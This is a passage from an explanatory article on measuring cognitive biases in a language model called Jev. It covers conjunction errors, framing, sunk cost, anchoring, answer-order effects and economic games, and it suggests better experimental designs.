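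Jev may have learned the answer to the famous problem without learning the rule. Textbooks and websites have explained the problem many times, so a system trained on them could repeat the answer from memory. Imperatrice and colleagues say that the contrast between the two versions doesn't prove memorisation. The versions differ in wording, and other differences might explain the result.

The 500 responses to each version are also less evidence than they sound, because they came from only two prompts, one for each order of the answers. *Typed Decision Models* reports studies in which rerunning the same questions changed at most about 1 per cent of Jev's decisions. A second response to the same prompt therefore adds almost nothing to the first.

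To get stronger evidence, Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more conjunction problems that varied in subject, wording and language, and collected 500 responses to each. Jev broke the rule in 54 per cent of responses. It was always wrong on nine problems and always right on eleven. If the problems were a random sample of their kind, the long-run error rate could plausibly be between about 35 and 73 per cent.

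Jev wasn't guessing, because it was completely consistent on 20 of the 30 problems, and a guesser would be right about half the time on each. Memory of one famous problem can't fully explain the results either, because Jev got eleven of the new problems right. It seems to respond to some features of the questions that agree with the rule in some cases and conflict with it in others. One such feature was the order of the answers. Reversing it changed Jev's accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent on two problems.

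Good calibration on average can hide errors like these, as it can hide opposite errors about politics and the economy. If Jev gave 1,000 answers a probability of 97 per cent each, it could be wrong on all 20 conjunction problems among them and still be right 97 per cent of the time. A proper scoring rule would penalise those 20 answers heavily, but training can correct such errors only if it includes enough of these questions.

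Memorisation affects other bias tests too. The cognitive reflection test included three adapted problems, which Jev also answered correctly, but all three were versions of verbal puzzles. The three famous numerical problems appeared only in their original form. Malberg and colleagues' scenarios are less famous, but they were online before the release of the models that Kraishan tested, so those models may have been trained on them as well. Testers can reduce the risk by writing several new problems for each bias that keep the logic but change the story.

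### Probabilities that move when choices don't

Some of Jev's biases did not show in its choices. Jev chooses the option to which it assigns the highest probability, so an irrelevant feature can change the probabilities a lot without changing the choice. In the original framing problem, its choices showed almost no framing effect. It chose the certain option in every response when the outcomes were framed as gains and in 97 per cent when they were framed as losses. In the human experiment, the share choosing the certain option fell from 72 to 22 per cent.

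But describing the outcomes as losses raised the average probability of the risky option by 34 percentage points. Judging by Jev's confidence figures, it rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent, not quite enough to change the choice. In an adapted problem, the loss wording lowered the probability of the risky option by 11 points. The direction of the effect therefore depended on the story, which is another reason to be cautious about a framing reversal found in only five scenarios.

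| Test | What Jev chose | What happened to its probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framing, original | The certain option in at least 97% of responses in both wordings | Risky option up 34 points with losses |
| Framing, adapted | Always the certain option | Risky option down 11 points with losses |
| Sunk cost, original | Never to invest | Investing up from 1% to 6–7% after earlier spending |
| Sunk cost, adapted | Never to invest | Investing up from 0% to about 9% after earlier spending |

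These shifts matter because programs often act on probabilities. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the probability is at least 80 per cent and otherwise passes it to a person. A shift from 83 to 77 per cent would not change Jev's choice, but it would send the request to a person.

The sunk cost shift was in the human direction in both versions, but it was too small to change any of the 2,000 choices. A reward that depended only on the choice would not discourage it. A proper scoring rule would penalise the shift if money already spent had no bearing on the right decision, but only slightly. If investing is always wrong, raising the probability the model gives it from 1 to 7 per cent adds about 0.005 to the Brier penalty.

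Anchoring affected Jev too. Imperatrice and colleagues told it the total from two dice, described a shoplifting case and asked for a sentence on a scale from three to nine months. They estimated its sentence as the probability-weighted average of the options. A total of 9 produced a sentence 0.3 months longer than a total of 3 did. In the human experiment, the same two numbers changed legal professionals' sentences by about 2.5 months.

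Jev's effect was about an eighth as large, but the scale didn't allow extreme sentences, which limited how far the average could move. Jev's confidence in every sentence was also low. The average sentence fell as the dice total went from 2 to 4 and generally rose from 5 onwards, so the effect of the dice on Jev wasn't simply a pull towards higher numbers.

The order of the options had a larger effect in a test of zero-risk bias, the tendency to prefer eliminating one risk completely to a larger reduction in total harm. In the adapted version, Jev chose the larger reduction in 99.6 per cent of responses when the zero-risk option came first and in 65.6 per cent when it came second. A tester who used only one order could have found either almost no bias or a substantial one.

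### Less cooperation or a different goal

Whether a choice in an economic game is an error depends on the player's goal. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that reasoning models cooperate less than ordinary ones. If rationality means earning as much as possible for oneself, their lower cooperation might look like the removal of a bias towards generosity.

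Suppose four players have 100 points each and can put any number of them into a shared pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among the players. Each point contributed returns only half a point to the player who contributed it, so a selfish player should contribute nothing. Each player ends up with 200 points if everyone contributes everything, and 100 if nobody contributes. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth ends up with 250 and the others with 150.

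Whether a player should keep the points or contribute them depends on whether the goal is the largest personal total or the largest group total, so neither choice is necessarily a mistake. When a prompt doesn't specify a goal, a reasoning model may be more likely to look for a selfish solution, and an ordinary model may be more likely to follow the norm of sharing. This would be a difference in how they interpret the task, not in how biased they are. In repeated games, keeping the points may also be a poor selfish strategy, because other players can respond by contributing less.

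A bias test would have to specify the goal. Contributing is an error if the tester has told the model to maximise only its own points in a single round, and keeping its points is an error if the tester has told it to maximise the group's total. The tester could also hold the goal and payoffs fixed and call the game either a teamwork exercise or a market exercise. A model that contributed more under one name would have a framing bias, whatever its average contribution.

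### The missing comparison

The most useful experiment would compare two copies of the same model that differ only in reinforcement learning. Developers rarely release such pairs. A company's older and newer chatbots usually differ in their training text, example answers and rewards, and sometimes in their architecture, so if the newer one shows less anchoring, there could be many causes.

Yao and colleagues came closer in their work on sycophancy by tracking open models across their saved training stages. The same method would work for anchoring and framing. DeepSeek has also released both R1-Zero and the pretrained model it came from, so researchers could test the effect of rewarding correct answers with no training on human solutions in between. The pretrained model might not answer in the required format, though, and a score near zero would then be weak evidence about its biases.

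Researchers could avoid that problem by giving a pretrained model just enough supervised tuning to answer the questions, then making two copies and training only one with reward. They would need to use new scenarios, present the answers in both orders, and record probabilities as well as choices. They would also need far more than five scenarios for each bias. In Kraishan's results, the difference in bias size between two models varied across scenarios with a standard deviation of up to about 0.2. With that much variation, researchers would need about 50 anchoring scenarios for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that training with reward had halved anchoring.
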